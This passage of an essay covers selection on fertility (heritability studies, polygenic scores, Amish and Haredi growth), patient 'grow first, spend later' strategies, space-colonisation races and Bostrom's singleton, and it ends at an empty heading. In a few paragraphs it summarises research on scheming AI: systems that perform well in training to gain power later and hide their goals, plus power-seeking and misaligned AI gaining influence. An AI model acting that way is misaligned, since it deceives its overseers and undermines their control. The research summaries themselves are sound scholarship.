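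The closest evidence on *wanting* children comes from the United States, where Rodgers and Doughty, as reported by Collins and Page, estimated heritabilities between 0.24 and 0.76 for people's desires, ideals and expectations about family size. The wish for children therefore varies partly through inheritance, so selection can act on it. These estimates don't show whether selection is acting on that wish or on something else that leads to births.

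### What DNA studies have found

*Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies* (Tropf, Stulp and colleagues, 2015) gave the first estimates of genetic influence on women's reproductive lives that did not rely on twins or families. It tested whether unrelated women who happen to share slightly more genetic variants also have more similar reproductive lives. *Complex genetics of female fertility* reports a later estimate from UK Biobank, a large British research database, in which common variants accounted for 29% of the variation in women's age at first birth.

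Finding the variants takes very large samples because each has a tiny effect. Barban and colleagues (2016) combined data on 343,072 people and found three main places in the genome associated with number of children, as *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* reports. Mathieson and colleagues studied 785,604 people in *Genome-wide analysis identifies genetic effects on reproductive success and ongoing natural selection* (2023) and found 43 places associated with either number of children or childlessness. These places are linked to the timing of puberty and menopause, sex hormones, endometriosis and age at first birth. Except for age at first birth, which people partly choose, these traits have more to do with the ability to have children than with the wish for them. Some variants had mixed effects. For example, versions of the gene ARHGAP27 were associated with more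 children but a shorter reproductive lifespan.

To see whether selection is changing a population, researchers add up many small genetic effects into a "polygenic score" for a trait. In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017) calculated such a score for years of education and compared it with the number of children of 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975. Women whose score was one standard deviation higher had 0.084 fewer children on average, and men had 0.054 fewer. Longer schooling does not fully explain this, because even among women who left with the minimum ten years of education, those with higher scores had fewer children.

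The difference came from early births. Women with higher scores had their first child later, but the score made no difference to family size if we exclude children born when their mothers were 21 or younger. They had fewer children in their twenties but more after 30, which made up for the shortfall except for the part due to births at 21 or younger.

Kong and colleagues estimated how fast the average score is changing in two ways. The first used the number and timing of children. A mother passes on half her genes, and women had 2.84 children on average, so the women's contribution to the change is (−0.084 ÷ 2) ÷ 2.84, or about −0.015 standard deviations per generation. Adding the men's contribution and allowing for the later births of high scorers gives −0.0104 per decade. The second compared the scores of people born in different decades. High scorers live longer, so the oldest people who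 survived to give DNA had misleadingly high scores. Among people born from 1940 onward, the average fell by 0.0122 per decade, which agrees well with the first estimate.

At about 0.01 standard deviations per decade, the average score would take a thousand years to fall by one standard deviation. The score captures only part of the genetic influence on education, and Kong and colleagues think the full genetic influence could be changing two or three times as fast. Even at that rate, a fall of one standard deviation would take more than three centuries.

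British data show changes of a similar size. *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* examined polygenic scores for 33 traits in 409,629 people and found several had shifted by about 5% of a standard deviation over 30 years of births. Emigration, or differences in who volunteered for the research, could explain some of these shifts.

Selection may not continue in the same direction for a thousand years. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, published in 2026, finds that variants now associated with more schooling became more common over the long run, whereas in twentieth-century Iceland they became less common. There were no schools in prehistory, so selection must have favoured those variants for some other effect.

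### The breeder's equation

Livestock breeders have a simple formula for predicting how much a trait will change in one generation:

change in the average = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is the average value of a trait among parents, counting each parent once per child, minus the average for their whole generation. If a farmer's cows average 20 litres of milk a day and he breeds only from those giving 24, the differential is 4 litres. With a heritability of 0.3, the next generation should give 1.2 litres more.

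Selection on family size happens without anyone choosing the parents, because larger families contribute more children to the next generation. Suppose ten couples have 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4 children, an average of 1.7. Averaged over the 17 children instead, family size is 2.53, because each family is counted once per child and childless couples are not counted. The difference between the two averages, 0.83, is the selection differential. With a heritability of 0.3, the next generation should have 0.25 more children per couple, raising the average to 1.95. If nothing else changed, fertility would pass replacement level one generation later.

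This is far faster than the change in Iceland. Selection acts more strongly on family size than on the education score because family size is almost the same thing as short-term reproductive success, while the education score is only weakly connected to it. Selection on family size also works on variation that already exists, but an inborn goal of long-run reproductive success would need new mutations.

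The formula assumes that the environment stays the same, and Estonian records show what can happen when it changes. In *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia*, Meitern and Hõrak (2025) used the population register to study people born between 1925 and 1977. At every level of education, parents who had their first child earlier had more children. In most groups, parents who started one standard deviation later had fewer children, by about 20% of the average family size. The difference was 30% for women with only primary education and 14% for women with degrees.

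If one standard deviation is about five years, a 20% reduction gives a selection differential of about one year. Multiplying that by the British heritability of 0.29 gives an expected fall of about three and a half months in the next generation's average age at first birth. But among women with higher education, the average rose from 24.4 for those born in 1966 to 27.4 for those born in 1977. Over those eleven years, changes in people's circumstances moved the average about ten times as far as selection would in a generation, and in the opposite direction. Selection may still have been acting, since first births might have come even later without it.

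### Families and faiths

Children resemble their parents for cultural as well as genetic reasons, and displacement can happen through either, so much of the evidence comes from comparing the family sizes of parents and children. The correlation is usually positive but weak. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* describes early studies of the British upper classes, in which the correlation between mothers' and daughters' family sizes ranged from 0.04 to 0.21. *Intergenerational fertility correlations in contemporary developing counties* also finds small correlations, which are stronger in the countryside and among women with no education.

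Even a weak connection has some effect because large families produce so many of the next generation's parents. In a Danish sample, the 8.8% of people born in 1968–69 who had at least four siblings accounted for 15.1% of births to their generation by the end of 1994. They were only about 26 then, so the figure will overstate their final share if people from large families started having children earlier.

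The link between parents' and children's family sizes does not always grow stronger as people gain more choice. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* finds that in France, after adjusting for social position, the link weakened by half between women born in the late 1920s and those born in the 1960s. Most earlier studies of rich countries had found it stable or rising.

Some religious groups pass on large family size much more reliably. The Amish, a Protestant group in North America who avoid much modern technology, grew from roughly 5,000 in 1900 to more than 400,000 by the mid-2020s, with very few converts. That is about 3.5% a year, or a doubling every 20 years. Couples typically have six or seven children, and about 85% or more of the children join the church as adults. If six children survive and 85% of them stay, each couple leaves about five Amish adults. With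 a generation of 27 years, that gives growth of 3.5% a year, which matches the observed rate. If this growth continued, the Amish would equal the present population of the United States in about two centuries.

Israel has about 1.4 million Haredi (ultra-Orthodox) Jews, around one Israeli in seven. Haredi women have about six and a half children each, down from more than seven in the early 2000s. Most Haredi children remain Haredi as adults, though estimates of how many leave vary. Because the Haredim are already a large share of the population, they could become a majority in Israel much sooner than the Amish could in America, even if their birth rate kept falling slowly.

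Isolation probably helps both groups to keep their large families. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran 2016) reviews models in which people learn about family size from teachers, colleagues and friends as well as from parents. In one, parents teach their children to value education, the children spend more time with teachers and other outsiders, and a preference for small families spreads through those contacts. In another, that preference can spread even when selection strongly favours large families, but only if people learn enough from their peers and don't conform too strongly to the old norm. The Amish usually finish formal schooling at about 14, mostly in their own schools, which limits their contact with outsiders.

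A community can therefore keep its birth rate high without having unusual genes. But over many generations, the people who leave may take with them any inherited tendency to question rules or seek novelty. Selection inside such a group might then favour willingness to stay as much as a desire for children.

### Will birth rates rise again?

The United Nations assumes that once a country's fertility has fallen low, it will fluctuate around a long-term average. Collins and Page replaced this average with the breeder's equation, using a heritability of 0.3 and 30-year generations. In their median projection, world fertility at the end of the century is 2.21 children per woman, compared with 1.82 under the UN's assumption. World population reaches 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion, and is still growing.

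The size of the increase comes almost entirely from Collins and Page's assumption that numbers of children follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that results when events happen independently at a constant average rate. With this distribution, the selection differential is exactly one child, whatever the average. Fertility in their model therefore rises by 0.3 children per generation in every country where it has finished declining. At that rate, Europe's fertility would rise from about 1.6 in the early 2010s to 2.45 after 85 years, close to their detailed projection of 2.46.

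The equation also puts no limit on the rise, so after ten generations it would add three children per family. In reality, selection would use up some of the inherited variation, which would lower heritability. *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* (Collins and Richards, 2012) proposed that the shocks which lowered fertility raised its heritability only temporarily.

Collins and Page's more important assumption for this century is that nothing new will reduce births. They admit that something might, such as new medical technology, or virtual reality so attractive that people spend less time with each other. But they argue that fertility can recover even as society keeps changing, because the people having most of the children have already kept their families large despite contraception, women's employment and higher incomes. It would take a new kind of influence to reduce their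 fertility.

Recent history is a reason to be cautious about fertility projections. The UN's figure for world fertility in 2026, 2.23, is already close to the level that Collins and Page projected for the end of the century. This doesn't refute their projection, because they used the UN's method for countries where fertility was still falling from a high level, but it shows how far birth rates can drop in less than half a generation. Hanson's *How Long Will Population Fall?* contrasts their projection, in which world fertility starts rising again around 2060, with papers suggesting that it may continue to fall far below replacement.

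Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, modelled selection on family-size preferences that are passed on culturally. Children get a preference for a large or small family from their parents, but in the first model people can adopt the lifestyle they prefer only if at least one of their role models already has it. At the start, 80% of people would prefer a small family, but almost nobody has seen one. When small families appear, they spread rapidly and fertility drops. Selection then reverses the drop, because people who still prefer large families have more children, who share the preference. Fertility recovers and continues to rise within the 25 generations of the simulation.

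This recovery depends on children faithfully inheriting a single preference. In the second model, people can have several preferences that affect fertility, some children disagree with their parents, and new lifestyles keep appearing. Fertility still recovers after its initial fall, but not to its old level, according to the Royal Society's *A fertile future?* (2014). Kolk and colleagues conclude that low fertility can last if new lifestyles that reduce childbearing keep appearing quickly. Selection then favours people who have children despite the existing lifestyles, but the next generation encounters new ones.

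Some demographers raise the more basic objection that a resemblance between parents and children does not guarantee growth. Suppose some couples have three children, but 40% of those children grow up to prefer small families. Each couple leaves only 1.8 children who will have large families, so the group shrinks. If everyone else has one child, who also prefers a small family, the whole population eventually dies out. Throughout the decline, people from large families would still have more children than people from small ones, so a researcher would find a positive correlation between parents' and children's family sizes.

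Even the group with the most children may have too few to replace itself. If religious couples have 1.9 children and secular couples have 1.2, the religious will become an ever larger share of a shrinking population. This is a realistic possibility, because birth rates have been falling in most poor countries and among both religious and secular Americans. It would count against the prediction that the population will grow, but religious couples would still displace secular ones while both groups shrank.

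The projections also depend on how a population's make-up changes as fertility falls. *Aggregating the Fertility Transition* uses data from 40 developing countries to show that mothers and daughters become less similar in family size early in the fall and more similar later, so a correlation measured at one stage is a poor guide to the next. Changes in which women bear the next generation's parents at first help to lower average fertility, and later slow its fall.

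The disagreement is mainly about facts that nobody can yet measure. The Amish have combined high fertility with high retention for more than a century. If even one such group keeps both, it will eventually make the whole population grow, however small the group is now. But if every such group eventually adopts small families, or loses most of its children to groups with small families, selection will not prevent a long population decline.

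### What is being selected?

A woman may have a large family because she longs for children, her church expects it, she had her first child at 19, or she did not use contraception carefully. We cannot tell these reasons apart by counting her children, even though they would lead to very different descendants.

The genetic evidence points most clearly to early births. In Iceland, early births accounted for the whole effect of the genetic score for education on family size, and Estonian parents who started earlier had more children in every educational group. Other findings make it doubtful that starting early is generally a deliberate strategy. *A polygenic score for age‐at‐first‐birth predicts disinhibition* finds that the genetic score for age at first birth also predicts problems with self-control, which appear in childhood and last into midlife. *Genetic and Phenotypic Associations of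 the Polygenic Score of Delay Discounting* (Fieder and Huber, 2026) finds that, among 5,693 Americans of European ancestry, those with a genetic tendency to prefer smaller rewards now over larger ones later also tended to have genetic scores for less education and an earlier first birth.

Such results compare one genetic score with another, so they don't prove that impatience causes births. A direct fitness maximiser might well have her first child at 19, but she would consider her great-grandchildren first. So if selection now favours impatience, it is making people slightly less like her in that respect.

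Selection also affects men and women differently. In Estonia, women with only primary education had the most children throughout the period, but among men born since the 1950s, those with higher education had more than other men. The register may exaggerate this difference because it misses some fathers, probably more often poorly educated ones. A gene that encouraged people to stay at school would therefore be selected for in men and against in women, and much of the effect would cancel out.

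The traits that lead to large families also change over time. *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* describes a collection of about 15,000 English men's wills from the sixteenth to the twentieth century, in which the richest men left nearly twice as many children as the poorest. With industrialisation, people with higher incomes came to have smaller families in most of the world, but in recent generations of Swedish men, those with higher incomes have larger families again. A gene that helped people to become rich would have spread, become rarer and then spread again over perhaps ten generations. Collins and Page also mention evidence that different genes affect fertility in different countries.

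None of these studies shows selection for direct fitness maximisation, because they measure births, schooling, hormones and impatience, not whether people are trying to maximise their long-run reproductive success. Rodgers and Doughty came closest by asking how many children people wanted, but people can want children without aiming to maximise their reproductive success. The Amish and the Haredim do not provide such evidence either. Most of their members have large families because they love children, believe that God wants them to or live where everyone else does, which makes them adaptation-executors or, at most, instrumental maximisers.

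Better contraception could make the wish for children matter more to selection. When people rely on contraceptives that are easy to forget, selection may favour forgetfulness. If most people used implants that worked for years unless a doctor removed them, careless people would have few unplanned children, and parents would increasingly be people who had chosen to have children. Selection would then act more directly on the wish itself, as Hanson's argument requires. It would favour people who wanted many children strongly enough to have the implant removed, even if they had never thought about fitness.

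## Could creatures with other goals keep pace by acting like maximisers?

A woman who wants her descendants to fill the world with music has good reason not to spend much on music yet. If she has a large family, saves most of her income and teaches her children to do the same, her family may be able to pay for far more music in a thousand years than if she founds an orchestra today. Until then, she and her descendants will live much as direct fitness maximisers would. If enough people with goals like hers follow the same plan, selection might favour their families without removing those goals.

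### Grow first, spend later

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a general version of this argument in 2013, which *Should we expect the future to be good* divides into three premises and a conclusion. If each generation shapes the next according to its own values, the people who care most about the future will have the most influence on it. Whatever they want for the future, they have reason to survive and to gather and defend resources. For example, if a rival is filling the universe with copies of himself, someone who wants it full of happy people will put off making people happy until she has expanded too or joined with others to stop him.

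Christiano concluded that selection favours patience, as some economic models of saving also suggest, but need not favour selfishness. He expected people's concern for their own near future to lose influence, and thought that what they want for the distant future is mostly altruistic. He argued that selection would not favour one long-term goal over another among agents who could plan for distant outcomes and reliably pass on their values. He thought history looks different because animals follow drives instead of planning this way, and because people, who can do so to some extent, can't reliably pass on their values.

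*Should we expect the future to be good* argues that we have no principled way to put a precise probability on a good future, because so many unknown factors will interact to produce it. But the claim about competition doesn't depend on Christiano's optimism, because patient people could keep pace with maximisers even if their goals were bad.

The argument assumes that resources and influence are useful for almost any goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tests this premise with a model in which an agent makes a series of choices, some followed by chance events, until it reaches a final outcome. Because the agent's goals are unknown, the model assigns values to the outcomes at random. Suppose one option leads only to outcome A, while another lets the agent choose later between B and C. Each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so the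 second option is better two times out of three.

Tarsney concludes that the premise has some truth but may not help much with prediction. We often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power unless we know its goals. A ship and a library, for example, make different things possible. The premise is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because an agent that can bring about any outcome can bring about the one it wants.

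In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) applied his argument to AI systems with goals that people did not intend. The assumption is that whatever such a system does to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size could do something analogous and gain about as much "flexible influence", which they could later use for any purpose. The name comes from a proof that the player who moves second in games like noughts and crosses cannot have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could put a mark anywhere and then use that strategy, since an extra mark never hurts. Both players would then win, which is impossible. Competition for the future is less symmetrical than noughts and crosses, and Christiano listed many ways the assumption could fail.

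### Could selection tell them apart?

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) imagines freezing human technology at its present level and letting selection act on people for a vastly longer time. He wonders whether direct fitness maximisers would come to dominate, or people who simply want as many children as possible, or instrumental maximisers seeking power for some other long-term goal.

The example is an analogy for AI systems that might perform well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith is unsure of the answer, and he warns that selection acts on genes, which build brains that learn their values, rather than on the values directly. But he finds it plausible that ideological groups with long time horizons would win in the end, and says that many of the groups that have come closest to maximising reproduction seem to be like this.

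One of his reasons is that ordinary values can easily become long-term ones. A man who is kind to his neighbours needs to change only a little to want a kind world in a thousand years. Another is that fitness itself is only one of many long-term goals that would lead someone to pursue fitness. If people arrive at long-term goals more or less at random, most of those who behave like maximisers will be instrumental maximisers.

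Selection cannot separate types that behave identically. If 1% of patient planners want descendants for their own sake and 99% want them for the sake of a faith, a family name or an art, those proportions will stay the same apart from chance. The second group, the instrumental maximisers, might do slightly worse because they have to do extra thinking. Carlsmith notes that an AI system with a hidden goal must work out why good performance serves that goal and watch for the moment to stop. If similar reasoning slowed the instrumental maximisers' growth by 0.1% per generation, their numbers would halve relative to the direct maximisers' in about 690 generations, or 17,000 years.

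Hanson predicts in *On Evolved Values* that our descendants will mainly value reproduction, but Christiano and Carlsmith give reasons to think that selection could make people behave as he expects without giving them the values he expects. People who mainly valued music, for example, would act like people who mainly valued reproduction until they began to spend their resources on music.

### What early spending costs

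Suppose resources grow by 5% a year when their owner reinvests everything, as a pure maximiser would. A music lover spends 1% of each year's growth on concerts, so her resources grow by 4.95%. After 1,000 years, she holds (1.0495 ÷ 1.05)^1,000, or about 62%, of what the maximiser holds. If she had postponed all her spending, she would hold as much as the maximiser.

| Share of each year's growth spent | Resources after 100 years, compared with a maximiser's | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
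|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 95% | 62% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 62% | 0.8% | almost nothing |
| 50% | 9% | almost nothing | almost nothing |

Spending only once is much less harmful. If she uses a tenth of her fortune to build a concert hall in the first year and then spends nothing, she will have 90% of the maximiser's resources after both 1,000 and 10,000 years.

Christiano uses the same distinction for people who care about both the present and the distant future. Such a person could set aside part of her wealth for the long term and never spend it on the present. She would start with a smaller share than someone who cared only about the long term, but her share would not keep shrinking.

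Growth of 5% a year could not realistically last for 1,000 years, and an earlier end would help people who spend a little as they go. If growth stopped after a century, someone who had spent 1% of each year's growth would have 95% of the maximiser's resources. She could then spend much more on music, as long as nobody could take the rest from her.

If growth never stops, she may never find a good time to start spending. Waiting another century at 5% growth would let her pay for about 130 times as much music, and her descendants will face the same choice a century later. Competition adds another reason to wait, because a family that starts spending will lose ground to families that don't. If the competition never ends, music lovers could keep their share of the world's resources forever without ever spending any of it on music.

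### Who could follow the plan?

Many people mainly want a good life for themselves and the people they know. They would gain nothing from the plan, because they would be dead before anyone could spend the money. They would fall behind both patient people and maximisers.

In the comments on Christiano's 2019 post, Wei Dai called the post's treatment of short-term preferences "too glib". He argued that if people would care much more about the long term after careful thought, then neglecting it now is a mistake, and losing influence even once could deprive them of much of what the universe might have offered. He also doubted that people could copy a rival's strategy if they couldn't understand it. Christiano accepted part of this. He was particularly worried that people might hand their resources to an AI system with the wrong goals because it seemed like a good idea at the time, and said this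 failure probably belonged on his list.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that evolved creatures have many separate drives and no single goal from which they could conclude that they should gather resources. It argues that truly intelligent AI systems would have to be similarly flexible and opportunistic.

That is a good description of most people, but a few do organise their lives around one distant aim, and a few may be enough to start a growing population. The objection is more serious for anyone who hopes the plan will preserve human nature. People want friendship, play and idle curiosity throughout their lives. If the music lover's descendants work and save for a thousand years, they may keep her goal but become quite unlike her.

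Several of Christiano's exceptions concern goals that are harder to pursue than others. An institution or AI system is easier to build for a goal whose success is easy to check, such as owning more land every year, than for a goal like living wisely. Large groups also coordinate more easily around simple goals. Some people's values depend on living humans deciding later what to do with the resources, so those people have to keep the humans alive and thinking clearly, which would be unnecessary for a machine with complete instructions. Where public opinion matters, values that are easy to argue for will win more support.

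Threats are another exception. Suppose a rival threatens to destroy half of everyone's resources, including his own. If he cares only about his share of what is left, he loses nothing by carrying out the threat. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible would lose half of them, so she has a reason to give in.

Some values rule out the winning strategy. A person who thinks it wrong to take land by force cannot copy a rival who expands by conquest. Someone who loves wild forests cannot turn them into farms for a thousand years and restore them afterwards, because many of the species would be extinct by then. Parents who want their own children to have an easy childhood cannot satisfy that wish by giving one to their great-grandchildren instead.

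### Would the goal survive the wait?

Carlsmith describes an objection he first heard from Katja Grace. Once an AI system is performing well only to gain power later, its final goal no longer affects how it behaves in training, so training might let that goal drift. The same could happen to a family of music lovers, because selection acts against members who stop saving but not against those who forget why they are saving.

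Suppose that in each generation, 1% of the families replace music with another equally long-term goal. After 40 generations, or 1,000 years, 67% will still be saving for music, and after 100 generations, only 37%. Direct maximisers could drift in the same way. If a maximiser's daughter decides that the family exists to glorify God, she may still have as many children as a maximiser would. Since there are many possible long-term goals, drift alone would not leave a world full of direct maximisers.

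Drift may not be random, however. People who save for decades can come to enjoy being rich and stop caring what the money was for. A family that saves every day and has no practice at spending can probably shift from wanting money for music to wanting money for its own sake more easily than the reverse. Families that want wealth and descendants for their own sake might therefore gradually replace the music lovers, even without growing faster.

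Organisations have a similar problem. Christiano expects a long-lived foundation's aims to move gradually towards those of the people available for hire. He also observed that organisations expand more easily if they value expansion for its own sake, while others have trouble choosing to expand for a later purpose without compromising it. Copied minds with good error correction could do better if they could keep learning without changing what they want.

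### A race to the stars

Postponing other goals looks most promising where the competition has an end. In one argument, two neighbouring civilisations start settling empty space at the same time. The first wants to create as many happy lives as possible, while the second only wants to spread. Both send out probes that build copies of themselves wherever they land, but the first also instructs its probes to start creating happy lives once there is nowhere left to settle.

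The instruction might take up a billionth of the data that each probe must already carry, and slow it by perhaps a trillionth. By the time the rival's probes had travelled ten billion light-years, the probes carrying the instruction would be about a hundredth of a light-year behind. Collisions and the uneven spacing of stars would matter far more. The lag would also have little time to grow, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies are receding so fast that probes can reach only those within some billions of light-years. If there were no limit to how far probes could reach, even this small disadvantage would eventually decide the race.

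*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) describes a race to colonise space that rewards spending everything on speed. Colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up their resources there and then launch "seeds" towards other oases. Nobody can enforce ownership of an empty oasis, so it belongs to whoever arrives first. After enough generations, the colonists at the front will be those with the highest sustainable speed, which is the distance between one settlement and the next divided by the time between them. A strategy is sustainable only if it allows each colony to found at least one successor on average.

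Suppose a colony grows for 100 years and then sends seeds ten light-years at half the speed of light. The journey takes 20 years, so the colonists advance ten light-years every 120 years. A rival group does the same but holds a ten-year festival at each oasis before launching. The first group covers 10,000 light-years in 120,000 years, while the rival group takes 130,000. When the rival group gets that far, it finds that the best oases have been occupied for thousands of years.

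Hanson also finds that, on average, only one of the seeds launched from an oasis at the front survives to found a new colony. If two regularly survived, colonists could launch earlier or aim further and still keep their line going, and those who did would move ahead of the rest. Frontier colonists have unlimited patience for investments whose returns keep up with the advancing wave, but they discount returns that fall behind it, so a plan to make music long after the frontier has passed would be worth very little to them.

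In this model, even colonists who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences and hurry after the frontier. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Resources that support fast growth would be gone, while much of the rest would lie unused. He admits that the model neglects property rights, other kinds of coordination, and slower waves of colonists with different preferences.

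Hanson's later account, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, leaves more room for other goals. He still expects colonists at the front to devote almost nothing to luxuries, though he thinks they could find value and happiness in their hard lives. But a lineage can stay competitive for a long time while occasionally diverting a tiny fraction of its resources to people who stay at oases far behind the front. Selection acts only weakly against this. Hanson assumes that conquering a developed oasis takes more resources than the oasis is worth, so the settlers can keep what they have.

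A lineage's share of the region behind the frontier then depends on how many settlements it founds there. Suppose one lineage makes up 90% of the frontier and leaves settlers at one oasis in 10,000, while another makes up 10% and leaves them at one in 100. The smaller lineage founds about 11 times as many settlements. If all the settlements spread at the same rate to the empty oases around them, the smaller lineage will occupy about 92% of the region. The settlers might value almost anything, because the race to the frontier did not select for what they do after leaving it.

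All of this assumes that technology has stopped improving and that nobody is coordinating the colonists. Hanson gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, doubts that travelling fast would use up a large share of the resources available to settlers. Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection has many generations in which to act, whereas probes that crossed between galaxies in one journey would go through far fewer. Sandberg calculates that such probes could travel at the highest practical speed using a very small fraction of the resources they could reach. Dust and radiation limit the useful speed, and extra fuel achieves little beyond that limit. Competitors might still waste resources by launching huge numbers of risky probes.

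Gathering resources first can also be better than leaving at once. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources sets off at 83% of the speed of light for a target 200 light-years away, and arrives after 240 years. Its rival could reach only 55% of the speed of light if it left at once, and would take about 361 years. But if the rival first collects resources from nearby stars, it can launch much faster probes and arrive after 214 years. It loses if it gathers for less than 7 years or more than 40. The richer group could also have gathered first, and Sandberg considers its decision to leave early a major mistake.

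He also finds that if two groups have the same technology and can see each other's plans, the one with more resources wins everything. It can send a probe to every target its rival has chosen and use the extra energy to get there first, so even a small lead in resources at the start can decide the outcome. If the music lover spent 1% of her growth on concerts for 1,000 years before the launch, she would start with 62% of the maximiser's resources and might arrive second everywhere. This gap would stop mattering only if both had enough resources to send probes at the practical speed limit, or if they had agreed before the launch who would get what.

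## Could selection be brought under control?

If two groups agree in advance who will own what, they have no reason to race for it. The argument for displacement assumes that no such agreement ever covers everybody, so selection continues long enough for displacement to happen. People might prevent displacement by changing which traits lead to reproductive success, so that selection favoured creatures like us. They might also stop competing altogether, or become so secure that it no longer mattered what their competitors did.

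### Changing the rewards

Bostrom proposes changing which traits are rewarded with reproductive success. Laws and other people's attitudes already affect who leaves descendants, he argues, so it is misleading to describe such a policy as helping the weak. A talent for armed robbery, for example, is more useful where there are no police. His main example is outsourcing by uploaded minds, which hire modules to do their thinking until no conscious mind remains. Banning this would be expensive, because modules would do many jobs best. He would rather tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds at a rate that lets them thrive.

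Suppose the wealth of uploads who outsource everything grows by 5% a year, while the wealth of those who keep their minds whole grows by 4%. If the two groups are equally rich, an annual tax of 0.5% on the outsourcers' wealth, paid to the others, makes both grow by 4.5%, so neither group gains on the other. If whole minds own only a tenth of the wealth, a tax of 0.1% is enough, and both groups grow by 4.9%. A society content with a small eudaemonic minority can therefore protect it cheaply.

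Bostrom doesn't want to favour eudaemonic agents everywhere, because he thinks most other agents would be harmless and many would be useful, as other species are to us. He cares about the total resources eudaemonic agents hold, so he would welcome unconscious, property-owning robots that made everyone richer, even if eudaemonic agents' share fell.

Bostrom gives three reasons why a subsidy may be needed even though people who value eudaemonic minds can spend their own money on them. Agents who care only about growth may become powerful enough to rob the others, by force or by influencing legislation. Some eudaemonic agents may also change their values, or have children who do, and at least as many agents must then change in the other direction to make up for it. Finally, the survival of eudaemonic minds is a public good, which people can enjoy whether or not they paid for it.

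For example, a million people might each be willing to pay £100 to ensure that such minds still exist in ten thousand years. If a fund of £10 million could ensure it, they would all be better off if each gave £10. But one gift of £10 makes almost no difference, so each of them spends the money on something else and the fund never starts. This problem mainly affects the distant future. Someone who wants to enjoy music now gets what she pays for, so a market would supply plenty of music for as long as the people who want it have money.

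### Why one country could not do it alone

A society that taxes growth will fall behind neighbours that don't, just as the music lover who spends part of each year's growth falls behind the maximiser. If it grows at 4.5% a year and a neighbour that starts equally rich grows at 5%, it will have 62% of the neighbour's wealth after a century. With the smaller tax, it would take five centuries to fall that far behind. Bostrom concludes that a local power can control selection inside its borders, but that selection will then act on the powers themselves. Governments that foresaw this might abandon their eudaemonic policies long before anyone overran them.

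He therefore argues that only a "singleton" could control evolution. By this he means a world order in which a single power makes the highest-level decisions and can prevent competition from reshaping that order. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code that people reliably enforced. It could leave most of life alone and allow experiments, provided it could step in later if one of them threatened its constitution. It could rule across interstellar distances by giving every colonist a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on, and it could delay colonisation until it knew how to do this.

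A singleton has no outside competitors, but it would still have to watch for internal changes that might overthrow it. Bostrom also accepts that an oppressive singleton could become global and permanent. He leaves open whether anyone should try to create one now.

### Governments, treaties and islands

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad or dominated by direct maximisers. Assadi's historical example is the rise of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from the same land, so they outnumbered the hunter-gatherers when the two groups fought over it. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. Most people would probably not have chosen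 this, but nobody in the Stone Age could have organised a worldwide decision.

Assadi describes three conditions that could each, in principle, prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. Bostrom's concept of a singleton covers the first two, since a singleton could be an alliance. Only the third is an alternative to a singleton, because people who are safe from attack don't need anyone else's agreement.

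Coordination sometimes works without a ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting places and moved along by one spot each day, so that everyone got a turn at the best ones. The fishers enforced the rules themselves, and anyone whose spot was taken would have noticed at once. It would be much harder to notice a distant country secretly copying uploads.

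Treaties between great powers also face a problem of commitment. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by giving the first country 60% of the disputed land, but the land would make that country stronger, and it might then demand the rest. Assadi suggests that countries could deposit money they would lose if they broke the treaty, or jointly build machines to enforce it. Both countries would have to be able to trust the machines. A 2015 programming contest asked entrants to sabotage software for checking nuclear disarmament in a way that expert readers would miss. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, which would let a country pretend to dismantle weapons it had kept.

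The Andaman Islands illustrate the third condition. Hunter-gatherers on the most isolated islands kept their way of life while farmers took over the continents, because farmers could not reach them. In future, groups might compete hard until they were as safe as these islanders, and then turn to what they valued. Distance might eventually protect them, since the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another in tens of billions of years. But nobody knows whether the most advanced technology will make it easier to defend or to attack.

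If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of the three conditions, its probability is at least:

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Assadi doesn't argue for particular numbers. Someone who thought each condition had an even chance of arising if the earlier ones failed would get at least 12.5%. To get below 1%, they would have to give each condition about an 80% chance. These figures are minimums because a world government might not control competition or last. Even one that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time the Earth will remain habitable. The calculation assumes that humanity avoids extinction and that AI systems don't seize power first.

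Assadi's own discussion suggests an exception to the claim that this result is inevitable. Technology now changes so fast that a practice that wins under one set of conditions may be obsolete before it has spread everywhere. If change stayed this fast, competition might never settle on one kind of winner. Assadi thinks that if technological change eventually slowed, though, selection might again have time to work.

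### Hanson's objections

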